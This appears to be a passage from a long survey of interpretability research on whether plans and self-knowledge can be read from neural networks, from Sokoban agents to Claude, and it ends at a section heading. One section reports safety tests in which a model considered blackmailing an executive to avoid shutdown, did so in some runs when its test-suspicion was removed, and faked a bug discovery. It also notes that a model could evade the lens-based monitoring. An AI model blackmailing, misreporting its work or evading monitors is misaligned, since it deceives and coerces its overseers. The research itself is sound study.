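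Taufeeque and colleagues set a harder test in 2024. They edited one step at a time, at 24,000 points during play in ordinary levels from the hardest set. Changing a box's direction to a particular alternative worked 49.3 per cent of the time, and at least one of the three alternatives worked in 82.5 per cent of cases. For the agent's own direction, the figures were only 7.1 and 20.7 per cent.

The edits to boxes seemed to work mainly when they did not lead to an obvious dead end, such as a box stuck against a wall. When the researchers stopped editing, the agent usually formed a better plan and followed it. Controlling such an agent through its plan therefore requires keeping the edit in place, because the network keeps repairing the plan.

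### Reading the plan without probes

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, re-examined the network from the 2024 study and found they did not need probes. They inspected all 96 channels by eye. In many of them, a strong activation at a square meant that a box or the agent would move from that square in the channel's direction. The pairs of numbers on the small board are an idealised version of these *path channels*.

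The real channels are less tidy. Each direction has several, some use negative numbers where others use positive ones, and many are offset from the board by a square or two. Some of the duplication is useful because two boxes may have to cross the same square at different times and in different directions. Short-term channels hold moves up to about 10 steps ahead, and long-term channels hold those between about 10 and 50. The second box's move can stay in a long-term channel until the first box has passed, and then it appears in a short-term one.

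Of the 96 channels, 59 are path channels, of which 20 represent box movements, 10 represent the agent's movements, and 29 combine several directions. Of the other 37, eight represent the agent's next action, eight mostly mark targets, and the researchers could not label the remaining 21.

The researchers checked this division by erasing what a channel had carried over from the previous step and letting the network recompute it from the current board. The channel could still respond to the current board but could no longer carry a plan from one step to the next. Doing this to the 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels. Because there are more path channels, the researchers also tried erasing a random 37 of them, and the loss was still 41.3 per cent. Most of the stored plan is therefore in the path channels, but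 the 10.5 per cent loss shows that the other channels also contribute.

They also edited channels at 10,000 points in play to make the agent take a different action, and counted a point as a success if any alternative action worked.

| Channels edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Next action, copied to every square | 99.7% |
| Next action, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box and agent movements together | 88.1% |
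| Box movements | 86.3% |
| Agent movements | 53.2% |

The two highest scores are the least informative about planning because they come from channels at the last stage before the output, which contain only the move the agent is about to make. The box channels represent moves much further ahead and are still effective. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the agent-movement channels scored poorly because they matter only when the agent is walking without pushing a box, and the test included pushes.

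The path channels did better than the 2024 probes, whose best figures were 82.5 per cent for boxes and 20.7 per cent for the agent. According to the 2025 study, the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan. An edit based on such a probe therefore changes those channels too.

### How the network extends a route

Because the researchers knew which channels held the plan, they could examine the weights that connect those channels. Some kernels start a route by adding activation next to a box or a target. Others, which they call *plan-extension kernels*, extend a route by copying an activation to the next square. In the "down" channel, for instance, a forward kernel copies it to the square below, where the box would be after a push down. A backward kernel copies it to the square above, so routes can also grow backward from the targets. Weaker kernels carry the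 activation from one direction's channel to another's, which lets a route change direction.

These kernels encode how each push changes a box's position, so they are part of a forward model. The theorems about capable agents don't show where in an agent to find such a model. Researchers found pieces of one in specific weights of this agent, though nobody had trained it to predict anything about the board.

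Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations, which stop a route from extending. These activations can also travel back along a route that has run into a wall and erase its last few squares, so that another route can grow. The researchers tested this on a larger level by forcing the activations at a wall to be positive. The network stopped backtracking and produced a route through the wall. In similar tests across 512 levels, the edit prevented the erasure in 85.1 per cent of cases for long-term channels and 48.9 per cent for short-term ones.

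When two routes lead to the same box, the short-term channels for different directions suppress each other until only one remains. Taufeeque and colleagues show this in a level with the same choice as the small board, where down-then-right and right-then-down are equally good. Both routes appeared at first, but only the one starting with "down" remained, because the "down" channel reinforced itself slightly more strongly. After the researchers removed the connections between the two channels, both routes stayed on the map.

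Researchers disagree about whether the agent searches. Bush and colleagues saw evidence that it evaluates routes and rejects bad ones. Taufeeque and colleagues had concluded in 2024, with low confidence, that it does not generate several plans and pick the one with the highest value, partly because they could not find a number that represented each plan's value. Their later study suggests that there is no separate number because the strength of a route's activations serves as its value.

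Such a score would also differ from the one in training. The agent loses reward for every step, so it ought to prefer short routes, and it usually takes them. But when the researchers started it with two unfinished routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each ending two squares from the target, it chose the longer one. When the longer route ended three squares from the target and the shorter one still ended two squares away, it chose the shorter one. The agent seems to choose whichever route connects first and most strongly, which normally favours short routes. An inspector who assumed that it was minimising steps would predict its choice correctly in most levels, but not when it chose the longer route here.

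Knowing the mechanism also helped to repair a failure. On boards much larger than those used in training, the activations faded after 10 to 15 squares and routes never joined up. Taufeeque and colleagues scaled up weights in the network, which let it solve a level of 40 by 40 squares, but their accounts of the repair are inconsistent. In their main text, they report multiplying the weights that update and maintain the path channels by 1.4. In their fuller account, they scaled the kernels for all the hidden channels. A factor of 1.2 solved the level, 1.4 left the network stuck in a loop, and scaling only the path channels' kernels worked less well. The repair supports their explanation of the failure, but it is not a precise adjustment of the plan alone.

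The same structures appeared in four more networks trained from different random starting points. An automatic method found between 28 and 36 planning channels in each, with extension kernels in all four and mutual suppression in most. The first network's structures are therefore unlikely to be a fluke.

An inspector can read the agent's plan but can't always explain why the agent chose it. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, works on another, and then returns to the first, and the researchers don't know how it decides when to switch. Moving the agent by one square or slightly changing an obstacle can also change its plan for no apparent reason.

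### How much depends on the board

The network is much easier to inspect because its layout matches the board. Every activation corresponds to a square, so a researcher studying the square in row 3, column 2 knows roughly where to look. A probe with 160 weights would be useless if the network spread the information about each square across thousands of activations. The matching layout also makes the kernels readable, since one square down on the board is one position down in the network.

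The architecture arranges the network's activations in a grid, but the network learned during training to use one channel for "down" and another for "right", and to extend routes from both ends. A robot's controller that takes in camera images and puts out motor commands might learn something equivalent, but its activations would not be arranged as a map of its surroundings. Researchers would have to discover the layout as well as the plan, and they could easily test for the wrong kind of plan, as the failed search for a schedule of actions shows.

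Evidence from other systems extends the finding only slightly. Bush and colleagues and the 2024 study both report signs of planning in a ResNet, a network with a different design that also plays Sokoban. Bush and colleagues have preliminary results for a DRC agent that plays a small version of Pac-Man, which, like Sokoban, is played on a grid. They leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

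Erik Jenner and colleagues reported in 2024 that a Leela Chess Zero network had learned to look ahead. The 2025 Sokoban study describes this as look-ahead of a few steps, and Bush and colleagues point out that Jenner's team did not test for a wider capacity to plan. The result is historically important as early evidence from inside a strong player, but it is far from a complete map of the agent's plans.

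### How much of the agent is in its plan

The map inside the DRC agent represents the agent's own future actions. Unlike the lamp on the delivery robot, it also guides them, since editing the map sends the agent down a different route. In this minimal sense, the map is a self-model.

The network's plan is mostly about what will happen to the boxes and contains very little about the agent. When Bush and colleagues gave the network levels with no agent on the board, it still planned routes from the boxes to the targets. It also made more mistakes about its own movements than about the boxes', which led them to suggest that it plans the boxes' routes first and fills in its own steps where needed.

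The agent's abilities affect the plan. For example, the network learned to reject routes through a corridor where the agent cannot get behind the box. But the network combines this knowledge with its knowledge of the board. The kernel that copies an activation one square down represents both a fact about boxes and a fact about what the agent can do to them. If the rules changed so that the agent could also pull boxes, the network would have no separate record of the agent's abilities for an engineer to update.

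The agent's plan represents its possible actions almost as the bare labels that Craik's account allowed for, without describing the agent's body. This works in Sokoban, where the agent fills one square, never runs out of energy and always moves exactly as commanded. But a delivery robot's plans depend on its width and its battery, so a map of arrows would leave out much of what an inspector needs to know.

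The agent sometimes walks in a circle near the start of a level without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. This looks like a more interesting kind of self-knowledge. Taufeeque and colleagues found in 2024 that circling gives the network time to compute. At the start of such a circle, the decoded plan had an F1 score of 51 per cent, compared with 68 per cent at comparable moments elsewhere, and it improved faster while the agent circled. Forcing the agent to wait for six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles. The researchers also trained versions that could stand still for a smaller penalty, and these replaced many of their circling steps with standing still.

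The agent's behaviour depends on the state of its plan, but the agent may not represent that state. A person who circled before pushing might say that she was not ready to move yet, whereas the agent may just drift when no route is strong enough to determine a move. Training would preserve this habit because it prevents irreversible mistakes. Evidence of self-monitoring would have to include a signal inside the network for how complete the plan is, and artificially raising that signal should make the agent stop circling and start pushing before its plan is ready.

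## Reading what a language model is about to do from its activations

A language model is harder to inspect than the Sokoban agent because its activations have no layout that matches anything a person can see. The model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and its actions are the tokens it writes, one at a time. If it works as an agent, some of these tokens form *tool calls*, which are lines in a fixed format that make other software do things such as search the web or send an e-mail.

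Most language models are *transformers*. For each token, a transformer keeps a long list of activations, the *residual stream*, and every layer reads this list and adds to it. Components called *attention heads* copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. To learn how a language model will end its sentence, researchers first have to find which token, layer and combination of activations carry that information.

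The same activations can also serve several purposes. Networks seem to represent more concepts than they have neurons, so a single neuron often responds to unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for *features*, directions in the space of activations that each represent one concept. Finding an active feature for "rabbit" doesn't show whether it is active because the text has just mentioned a rabbit, because rabbits fit the topic, or because the model is going to write the word.

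### A rhyme chosen before the line

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for plans in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it the first line of a couplet, about someone who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". Claude answered, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected the model to improvise the line and choose a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

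To trace the choice, they trained a *replacement model* that imitates part of Claude's computation with 30 million features. Only a few of these are active on any text, and a person can often label one by looking at the texts that activate it. Working backwards from "rabbit", the researchers found that some of the features that mattered most stood for "rabbit" and "habit" and were active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line.

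Because this trace describes the replacement model, the researchers also intervened on Claude itself. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Claude wrote about "a powerful habit" instead. The comparison with a starving animal disappeared too, so the planned word had shaped the words leading up to it. The researchers could also make Claude end a line with a word that did not rhyme. When they inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, Claude ended its line with the inserted word in 70 per cent of cases. A couplet about moonlight, for example, ended "Upon the meadow's verdant green". One of the successes they print for "rabbit" ends in "hare", which suggests that the feature represents the animal more than the exact word.

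This is good evidence of causal use, and it concerns something the model itself is about to do. Changing the same features at other tokens of the carrot couplet had no effect, so the edit did not simply make the word more likely everywhere. The result is weaker evidence that what a model is about to do can be read from its activations, because a person who had seen the first line might also have guessed "rabbit".

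The method has limited coverage. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Claude may have written the others without planning, or the replacement model may have lacked the right features. Across all the kinds of prompt they tried, the method gave satisfying insight about a quarter of the time, and even then captured only a small fraction of the mechanism. The difference between Claude and the replacement model is put into "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. The method also copies from Claude which earlier tokens each attention head attends to, without explaining how those tokens are selected.

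### Plans and reminders

Outsiders cannot repeat this experiment because Anthropic does not release Claude's weights. Several groups have tested models with public weights instead, and their conclusions conflict, partly because they count different things as planning.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for planning. An internal representation must cause the model to produce a particular later word, and it must also cause the model to produce earlier words that lead up to that word. They point out that a probe could predict many future tokens when a model writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, even though the model needs no plan to write this sequence.

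Hanna and Ameisen's simplest test uses sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To choose "an" over "a", the model must already have selected "accountant". They tested five of Alibaba's Qwen-3 models. The smallest always wrote "a", while the largest, with 14 billion weights, wrote "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that needed it. Features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article. Removing such features made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five corrected many errors.

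The "accountant" feature influenced "an" mostly through other features, not because its own direction happened to point partly towards "an". When Hanna and Ameisen boosted the feature while freezing all the others, most of the effect disappeared. They had found a plan, but it extended only one word ahead. When the same models completed couplets, they often identified a rhyme early but rarely adjusted the rest of the line to lead up to it.

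In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot couplet to Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google. The model finished it with "a crunchy habit", but the features for "habit" had an effect only at the last word, so the model had improvised the rhyme. On programming tasks, it sometimes planned and sometimes improvised. One task was to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. A feature that promoted "1" was already active when the model wrote a comma eight tokens before the "1". When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test. However, the feature may represent the instruction to use the second element, and suppressing it could have removed that instruction from the model's processing.

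The same doubt applies to the broadest positive claim. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) conclude that planning is universal in the 23 models they tested, which have between 1 and 32 billion weights. They averaged the activations at the end of lines that rhyme with one word, for example "wing", did the same for lines that rhyme with another, such as "light", and took the difference. Adding this difference to the activations at the last word of a new first line changed both the rhyme of the second line and the words leading up to it. A line that had begun "Soaring above where true joy" and ended in "sing" became "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

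Maar and colleagues also removed the first line and the final word and asked each model to complete what was left. The models chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the middle of the line was already leading toward that rhyme.

But a model could produce such lines without storing a plan. Suppose the delivery robot carries a slip with the address on it and rereads the slip at every junction. Each turn brings the robot closer to the destination, and changing the address changes every later turn, even though the slip contains no route. A language model could similarly attend to the last word of the first line whenever the rhyme affects its next word. Altering the activations at that word would then change the second line, just as changing the address changes the robot's turns.

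In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) separated these possibilities by comparing the last word with the line break after it. They trained probes on activations from Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models. In the largest model of each family, the probes predicted the coming rhyme much better from the line break than from the tokens that followed. They then replaced the activations at a single token with those from a poem with a different rhyme.

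In Gemma-3-27B, editing the activations at the line break produced the other rhyme in up to 63 per cent of lines. The rate varied from 40 to 90 per cent among the five pairs of poems tested. The edit worked best from around layer 30, where edits to the last word stopped working, so the model had apparently moved the information from the last word to the line break. Ma and Rui traced most of this transfer to five attention heads. In every other model they tested, including a Llama model with 70 billion weights, changing the line break did almost nothing, while changing the last word worked throughout. An observer can read the rhyme at the line break in those models, but the models get it from somewhere else.

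Maar and colleagues' results agree with this more than their conclusion suggests. Edits to the line break had a strong effect in only two of the model sizes they tested, Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. A few models therefore seem to store a rhyme in advance, as Claude does, while many others can write towards one by looking back at earlier text.

Rhyme may also be an unusually favourable case, since a poem's rhyme scheme makes it predictable that a certain kind of word is coming. When Ma and Rui trained the same kind of probe on ordinary text, it predicted the token eight places ahead no better than a guess based on word frequencies.

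### The J-space

All these studies started with a particular word or rhyme to look for. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) presents a way to list the words a model is ready to use without choosing candidates beforehand. The work was mostly on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Suppose someone slightly changes one number in the residual stream at a middle layer. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final activations, at that token and at later ones. The rates at which each final number responds to each middle number form a table, called a Jacobian matrix. A table computed from one text would reflect the peculiarities of that text, so the researchers averaged over a thousand texts:

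*J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(middle)*

They combined this with the model's last step, which converts final activations into a score for every token. This gives one direction per token at each layer. Activations that point strongly along the direction for "spider" make the model more likely, on average across many contexts, to say "spider" now or later. They call this tool the *Jacobian lens*.

The *J-space* consists of all the activations one can build by adding positive amounts of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. The part of real activations that lies in the J-space never accounts for more than a tenth of their variance.

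To test whether this small part matters, the researchers swap the activations for two words and leave the rest unchanged. Suppose a layer had three activations, (5, 1, 7), and the first two measured "fight" and "light". After the swap, they would be (1, 5, 7). In one couplet, the lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line, which Claude ended with "coming fight". When the researchers swapped "fight" and "light", Claude wrote "morning light" instead. The word before the rhyme changed too, as it had in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

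In another experiment, Claude saw a record of choices between A and B that ended in A. It was told that the latest outcome had made it happy or sad, and was asked to consider whether to repeat or switch. Before it answered, the lens showed words such as "repeat" in the happy case and "switch" in the sad one. Swapping these representations reversed Claude's choice in both cases. Because the prompt had named both strategies, the lens revealed which one Claude had selected but not how it might come up with a strategy of its own.

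Most of the numerical evidence is about facts rather than actions. To answer how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Claude has to work out "spider" without writing it. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" in its activations, its answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, the swap produced the predicted answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

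Exchanging the animals took effect earlier in the network than exchanging the numbers, which suggests that the direction for "spider" did not work only because it contained some "8". In a further test on 90 questions, the researchers found each hidden concept without using the lens and split its representation into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. Exchanging the inside part changed the answer in 61 per cent of cases. Exchanging the outside part, which was much larger, changed it in only 28 per cent, and in 6 per cent when the researchers stopped that part from affecting the J-space.

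The J-space therefore passes the test of causal use for this kind of reasoning. Nearly all the evidence comes from Anthropic's models. However, anyone can compute the lens for a public model, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* tries to reproduce a small example on one.

### What happens outside it

Gurnee and colleagues also found tasks for which the J-space did not matter. They gave Claude a passage in Spanish and exchanged "Spanish" for "French" while it read the question:

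| Task | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Does the passage switch languages partway? | Yes | Yes |

The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens during all these tasks, including the last two, where changing it had no effect. Someone watching the lens during the continuation would have identified the language correctly, but from a representation that was not guiding the writing.

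In other cases, the lens does not show the relevant information at all. When Claude continues a text whose lines are all about the same length, it has to track that length to know where to break the line. No numbers appeared in the lens during this task, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not move the break. When Claude was instead asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. Breaking a line is one of the model's own actions, and an inspector relying on the J-space would have no warning of it.

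To estimate coverage more broadly, the researchers removed the ten strongest J-space directions at each token, except those for words Claude was about to write. The heaviest version of this removal reduced Claude's score on two-step questions to almost zero, but hardly affected its ability to answer multiple-choice questions, judge whether a text is positive or negative, or find an answer in a passage. Claude's performance in mathematics fell much less when it could write out its working, presumably because it no longer had to hold the intermediate results internally.

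The lens can identify only concepts that have a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two words. It shows almost nothing in the first third of the layers, and the researchers do not know whether this reflects how Claude works or a fault in the lens. They also warn that a model might practise a harmful behaviour so much that it no longer uses the J-space to carry it out.

### Thinking of an action without taking it

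The words in the lens do not always show what the model intends to do, because they can also name an action that it has only recognised as possible. In one safety test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads e-mails which reveal that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down. Before Claude had written anything, the lens showed "leverage" and part of the word "blackmail". Claude had recognised the opportunity, but it never attempted blackmail in 180 runs on six versions of the test.

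The lens also showed "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that Claude suspected a test. When the researchers removed a set of such words from its activations, Claude attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. Its suspicion was therefore one cause of its good behaviour, though it still refused on ethical grounds in most runs.

A second experiment shows more clearly that a readable objection can fail to predict an action. The researchers found out which of two social goals Claude preferred, such as improving animal welfare or keeping food cheap, and then wrote the start of its answer, choosing the less preferred goal. The word "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens, yet in 88 per cent of cases Claude went on to argue for the goal they had chosen.

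It can also be unclear whom a word describes. Sofroniew and colleagues, cited by Gurnee and colleagues, found that the same directions in a model's activations represent an emotion whether the user, a character or the model's own assistant persona has it, so a reading of "panic" could describe any of them.

In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some software, then decided to insert one and report it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" at the comma where the model changed course, and "fake" as it wrote the verb "add", before its text contained any hint of deception. This was the closest the lens came to detecting a harmful action in advance, but it is a single transcript. Whether such a reading would make a useful alarm also depends on how often "fake" appears when the model does nothing wrong.

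A training experiment gives better evidence that the J-space guides conduct. The researchers taught Haiku 4.5 to give ethical reflections if someone interrupted a task and asked for them. They then tested it without interruptions, in situations where an agent had faked a bug and had to report on its progress. Its dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, and words such as "honestly" and "ethical" became more common in the lens. Removing 176 of these words raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the original model's score unchanged. On a second test of deception, removing such words reversed only part of the improvement.

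### Translating activations into sentences

Reading "spider", "legs" and "eight" from a model's activations does not show how the three concepts are related. To recover whole statements, some researchers use a language model to translate the activations into text. One approach inserts the activations into a new prompt and has the model describe them. Another trains an *activation oracle* to answer questions about the activations it receives. A *natural-language autoencoder* turns activations into text and then tries to rebuild them from the text alone, so the text has to preserve as much information as possible. According to Gurnee and colleagues, these methods can express relationships and longer concepts that their lens misses, but they require much more computation and may produce confabulations, which are statements with no basis in the activations.

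The risk arises because the translator can predict text well even without much information from the activations. Suppose it can recover only "poem", "carrot" and "grab it" from Claude's activations, and someone asks how the next line will end. It may guess "rabbit" and be correct even if the activations contained no planned word. High accuracy on questions kept out of training would not rule this out, because the translator could guess those answers too.

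A fairer test would give a second translator the original text without the activations, and credit the first only with what it gets right that the second does not. Researchers could also use cases where the obvious guess is wrong. If they insert "green" at Claude's line break, a faithful translator should stop predicting "rabbit". They could also check a description by rebuilding the activations from it. A false description should make the rebuilt activations less accurate, but one false detail in a mostly true description might make very little difference.

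Even an accurate translation of a model's activations does not show that the model uses the information in them. Hanna and Ameisen raise this objection to a 2025 study by Pochinkov, who decoded the topic of an upcoming paragraph by inserting activations into a new prompt and took success as evidence of planning.

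## Experiments on what language models report about themselves

An inspector who does not trust a translator could ask the model about itself. Language models describe themselves fluently, but a description can have at least three sources. The model may repeat writing from its training data about AI and how people think. It may also infer the description from its own output, as any other reader could. Or the description may depend on the internal state it describes, and only this third kind counts as introspection.

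*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four requirements for an introspective report. The report must be accurate, and it must depend causally on the state it describes. A model trained to call itself a transformer is accurate when it does so, but it would give the same answer whatever its internal state. The causal influence must also stay inside the network, so a model does not qualify if it infers from its own odd replies that a user has tricked it. Finally, the model must represent the fact that it is in the state before it says so. Suppose researchers push a model's activations towards the word "love" and ask what it is thinking about. It may start with "I am thinking about", as almost any answer would, and then write "love" because the push has made that the most likely next word. The answer is accurate and the state caused it, but the model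 never represented the fact that it was in that state. Lindsey acknowledges that his experiments give only indirect evidence on this last requirement.

### Predicting oneself better than an outsider can

One way to rule out training text as the source of a model's self-reports is to give an outsider the same text and test whether the model still describes itself more accurately. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) did this with models that are now several generations old. The models had to predict properties of their answer to a given prompt, such as its second character or whether it would choose the option that brings in more money. The questions did not ask for the answer itself, because a model could produce that by ignoring the word "suppose" in the question and responding to the prompt. The models also had to reply without first reasoning in writing.

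In one pairing, the researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 70B (trained it further on a smaller set of examples) to answer such questions about its own behaviour. They then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, a stronger model, on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour. Both models had to predict Llama's answers to kinds of prompt that were not in the training. The researchers also repeated the experiment with the two models' roles swapped.

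| Model whose answers were predicted | Llama's accuracy | GPT-4o's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 36.6% | 49.4% |

Each model predicted its own answers better than the other model could, so a difference in general ability cannot explain the result. A lack of data does not explain it either, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35 per cent after 10,000 examples. The advantage depended on training. Before training, GPT-4o predicted its own answers correctly 32.6 per cent of the time, not much better than always guessing the most common answer. The older GPT-3.5 had an advantage of less than one percentage point even after training.

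The trained models could also predict, to some extent, how often they would give each answer. If a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60 per cent of the time, "bear" 30 per cent and "bat" 10 per cent, it should predict a 70 per cent chance that the second letter is "a". On a test like this, training Llama on its own behaviour reduced its average error from 23.0 to 8.7, while cross-prediction training reduced it only to 21.3. The models did not learn these frequencies from the training examples, which showed only the most likely answer to each question.

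Binder and colleagues then changed a model's behaviour to test whether its predictions about itself would change to match. They fine-tuned the self-predicting GPT-4o on 1,000 answers written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also changed its answers to other prompts. This training included no new questions about the model itself. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 per cent of the time.

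They suggest that the models simulate themselves. Asked for the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", a model might first compute "Fuji" in its middle layers and then extract the "u" in later ones. A single pass through the network cannot simulate a whole film review, so this would explain why the models failed to predict properties of longer outputs, such as the sentiment of a review they would write, the name of a story's main character or the length of a response.

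The models also showed no advantage in predicting whether they would change an answer if a user said "Are you sure?", which an inspector might want to know. Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5 per cent accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5 per cent. Training in self-prediction hardly helped on other tests of self-knowledge, or on a test of coordinating with a copy of the same model.

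### What an advantage over other models proves

Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald offered a simpler explanation of such results in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025). In Lindsey's summary, they argue that models are better at predicting models similar to themselves, and a model is most similar to itself. When Song and colleagues controlled for similarity, they found that models had no further advantage in predicting themselves. They studied models' knowledge of language, and some of the models were small, so the finding may not apply to every kind of self-knowledge.

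Binder and colleagues' main comparison cannot exclude this explanation, because Llama and GPT-4o come from different companies and differ in many ways. A close relative of Llama, fine-tuned on Llama's behaviour, would have provided a stricter test. The experiment that changed GPT-4o's behaviour cannot exclude the explanation either, since the altered model is still more similar to itself than to its earlier version. Lindsey accepts that a model has privileged access to the abstractions it has learned, but he would call this ability self-modelling and reserve "introspection" for access to current internal states.

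Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that even privileged access would not be enough for introspection. A model uses its hidden activations to judge whether a review is positive, but nobody concludes from this that it is introspecting on them. They therefore also require *second-order computation*, meaning that the model must represent something about its own representations, such as "my answer was a guess". A model that simulates its own answer and reads off a letter has privileged access but need not represent anything about its own processing. They compare this to the difference between computer programs that only use the values in their memory and programs that can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them.

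An experiment can easily seem to require privileged access when it doesn't. Li Ji-An and colleagues labelled sentences according to the activations they produced in a model, showed the model some labelled examples, and asked it to label new sentences. The model did well, which looked like evidence that it could monitor its activations. But Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers did as well or better using only the words' initial encodings, before the network had processed them. When they used arbitrary labels unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always giving the most common label. The model had probably inferred the original labels from what the sentences had in common, as a person could have done.

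The same control undermined a study of belief by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, which asked models how strongly they believed a fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France, when the prompt contradicted it. Singh and colleagues gave their classifiers only two names, for example "France" and "Rome", and the classifiers matched or beat the two models' published scores on all four measures.

In a separate paper, Song and colleagues defined introspection as a process that gives a system information about its internal states more reliably than any process a third party without special knowledge could use with the same amount of computation. This standard is hard for self-prediction to meet, because an inspector who can run Llama on a prompt will learn the second character of its answer with certainty, using about as much computation as asking Llama to predict it. Binder and colleagues say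 their tasks have no practical use for this reason. Self-prediction would be useful where running the model is dangerous or expensive, but the models could not predict long and complicated actions.

### Habits that models can describe

In other experiments, researchers give a model a disposition and then ask the model about it. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to make risky choices without telling them that the choices were risky. Lindsey reports that one such model, when asked to describe its predisposition in deciding between two lotteries, answered "Risk-seeking".

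In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Dillon Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini to choose between options according to randomly generated numerical weights. Suppose a model is choosing a flat, with weights of 0.6 for light and −0.3 for distance from work. A flat that scores 8 for light and 6 for distance has a total score of 0.6 × 8 − 0.3 × 6 = 3.0, and one that scores 5 and 1 has a total of 2.7, so the model should choose the first. The researchers then asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute. The models answered accurately without seeing any of their own choices, and further training improved their answers.

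The weights were random, so the models could not have learned them from general writing about flats or AI. Singh and colleagues agree that the study has strong controls against inference from the input. But the models may have stored a separate fact about themselves during training instead of consulting the weights that guided their choices. Adam Morris and Plunkett call this problem *causal bypassing*. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* that an intervention may produce an accurate self-report by a route that does not pass through the state the report describes. For example, training a model on flats could teach it to prefer light ones and, separately, to say that light matters to it. The statement would then be an explanatory self-model that stayed accurate only until someone changed the preference by other means.

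Researchers could test for a bypass by changing the weight that a trained model uses in its choices and asking the model about it again. If the choices changed but the answer did not, the model would have been reciting a learned answer. Wang and colleagues ran a partial version of this test by training only a *steering vector*, a fixed list of numbers added to a model's activations, to make the model seek risk. The model could still describe the tendency. Lindsey takes this as a sign that such self-knowledge comes at least partly from introspection. But a vector applied to every response can influence the model's choices and its self-descriptions separately, so a bypass remains possible.

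### Planting a concept and asking about it

Lindsey's own experiments, which he first published in October 2025, make the internal state itself the thing that researchers control. To plant the concept of bread in a Claude model, he recorded its activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. He then added a multiple of the difference to its activations during an unrelated conversation:

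*h′ = h + α (a(bread) − a(average))*

If the network had two activations, and they were (3, 1) for bread and (1, 1) on average, the difference would be (2, 0). Adding this difference at a strength α of 2 would change a state of (5, 7) to (9, 7). In the conversation, the researcher told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its network and asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about.

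A trial counted as a success if the model said it noticed something before mentioning the concept, named the concept correctly, and wrote coherently. Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, the most capable models in the study, succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer and strength. The other released Claude models succeeded less often. None of the released models claimed to notice a thought in 100 trials without one. Versions of these models whose final training made them less likely to refuse requests sometimes gave many false alarms. So did models trained only to predict text, which did no better than chance overall.

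The order of the reply matters because planting a concept makes a model more likely to write the word for it. If the model had written "bread" first, it could have noticed the odd word in its own text. To check whether planting concepts simply made the model say yes, Lindsey also planted them while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was no. Opus 4.1 did not say yes more often.

Most trials failed. In one, with "ocean" planted, the model denied detecting any thought and then remarked that the ocean remained calm. Detection also depended heavily on the question. When the researcher just asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the set-up, only 2 out of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the concept.

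Another of Lindsey's experiments tested whether a model can tell if it meant to say something. He showed the model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and forced its reply to be an unrelated word such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually said it was an accident. But if he had planted "bread" in its activations while it read the sentence, it often accepted the word as its own. Planting a different word did not have the same effect, and neither did planting "bread" after the forced reply. The model therefore seems to decide whether it meant a word by checking what it was representing before the reply. The effect was strongest when he planted the word at an earlier layer than the one where the model best detected planted thoughts, so the two abilities probably rely on different mechanisms.

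### Noticing an anomaly without knowing what it is

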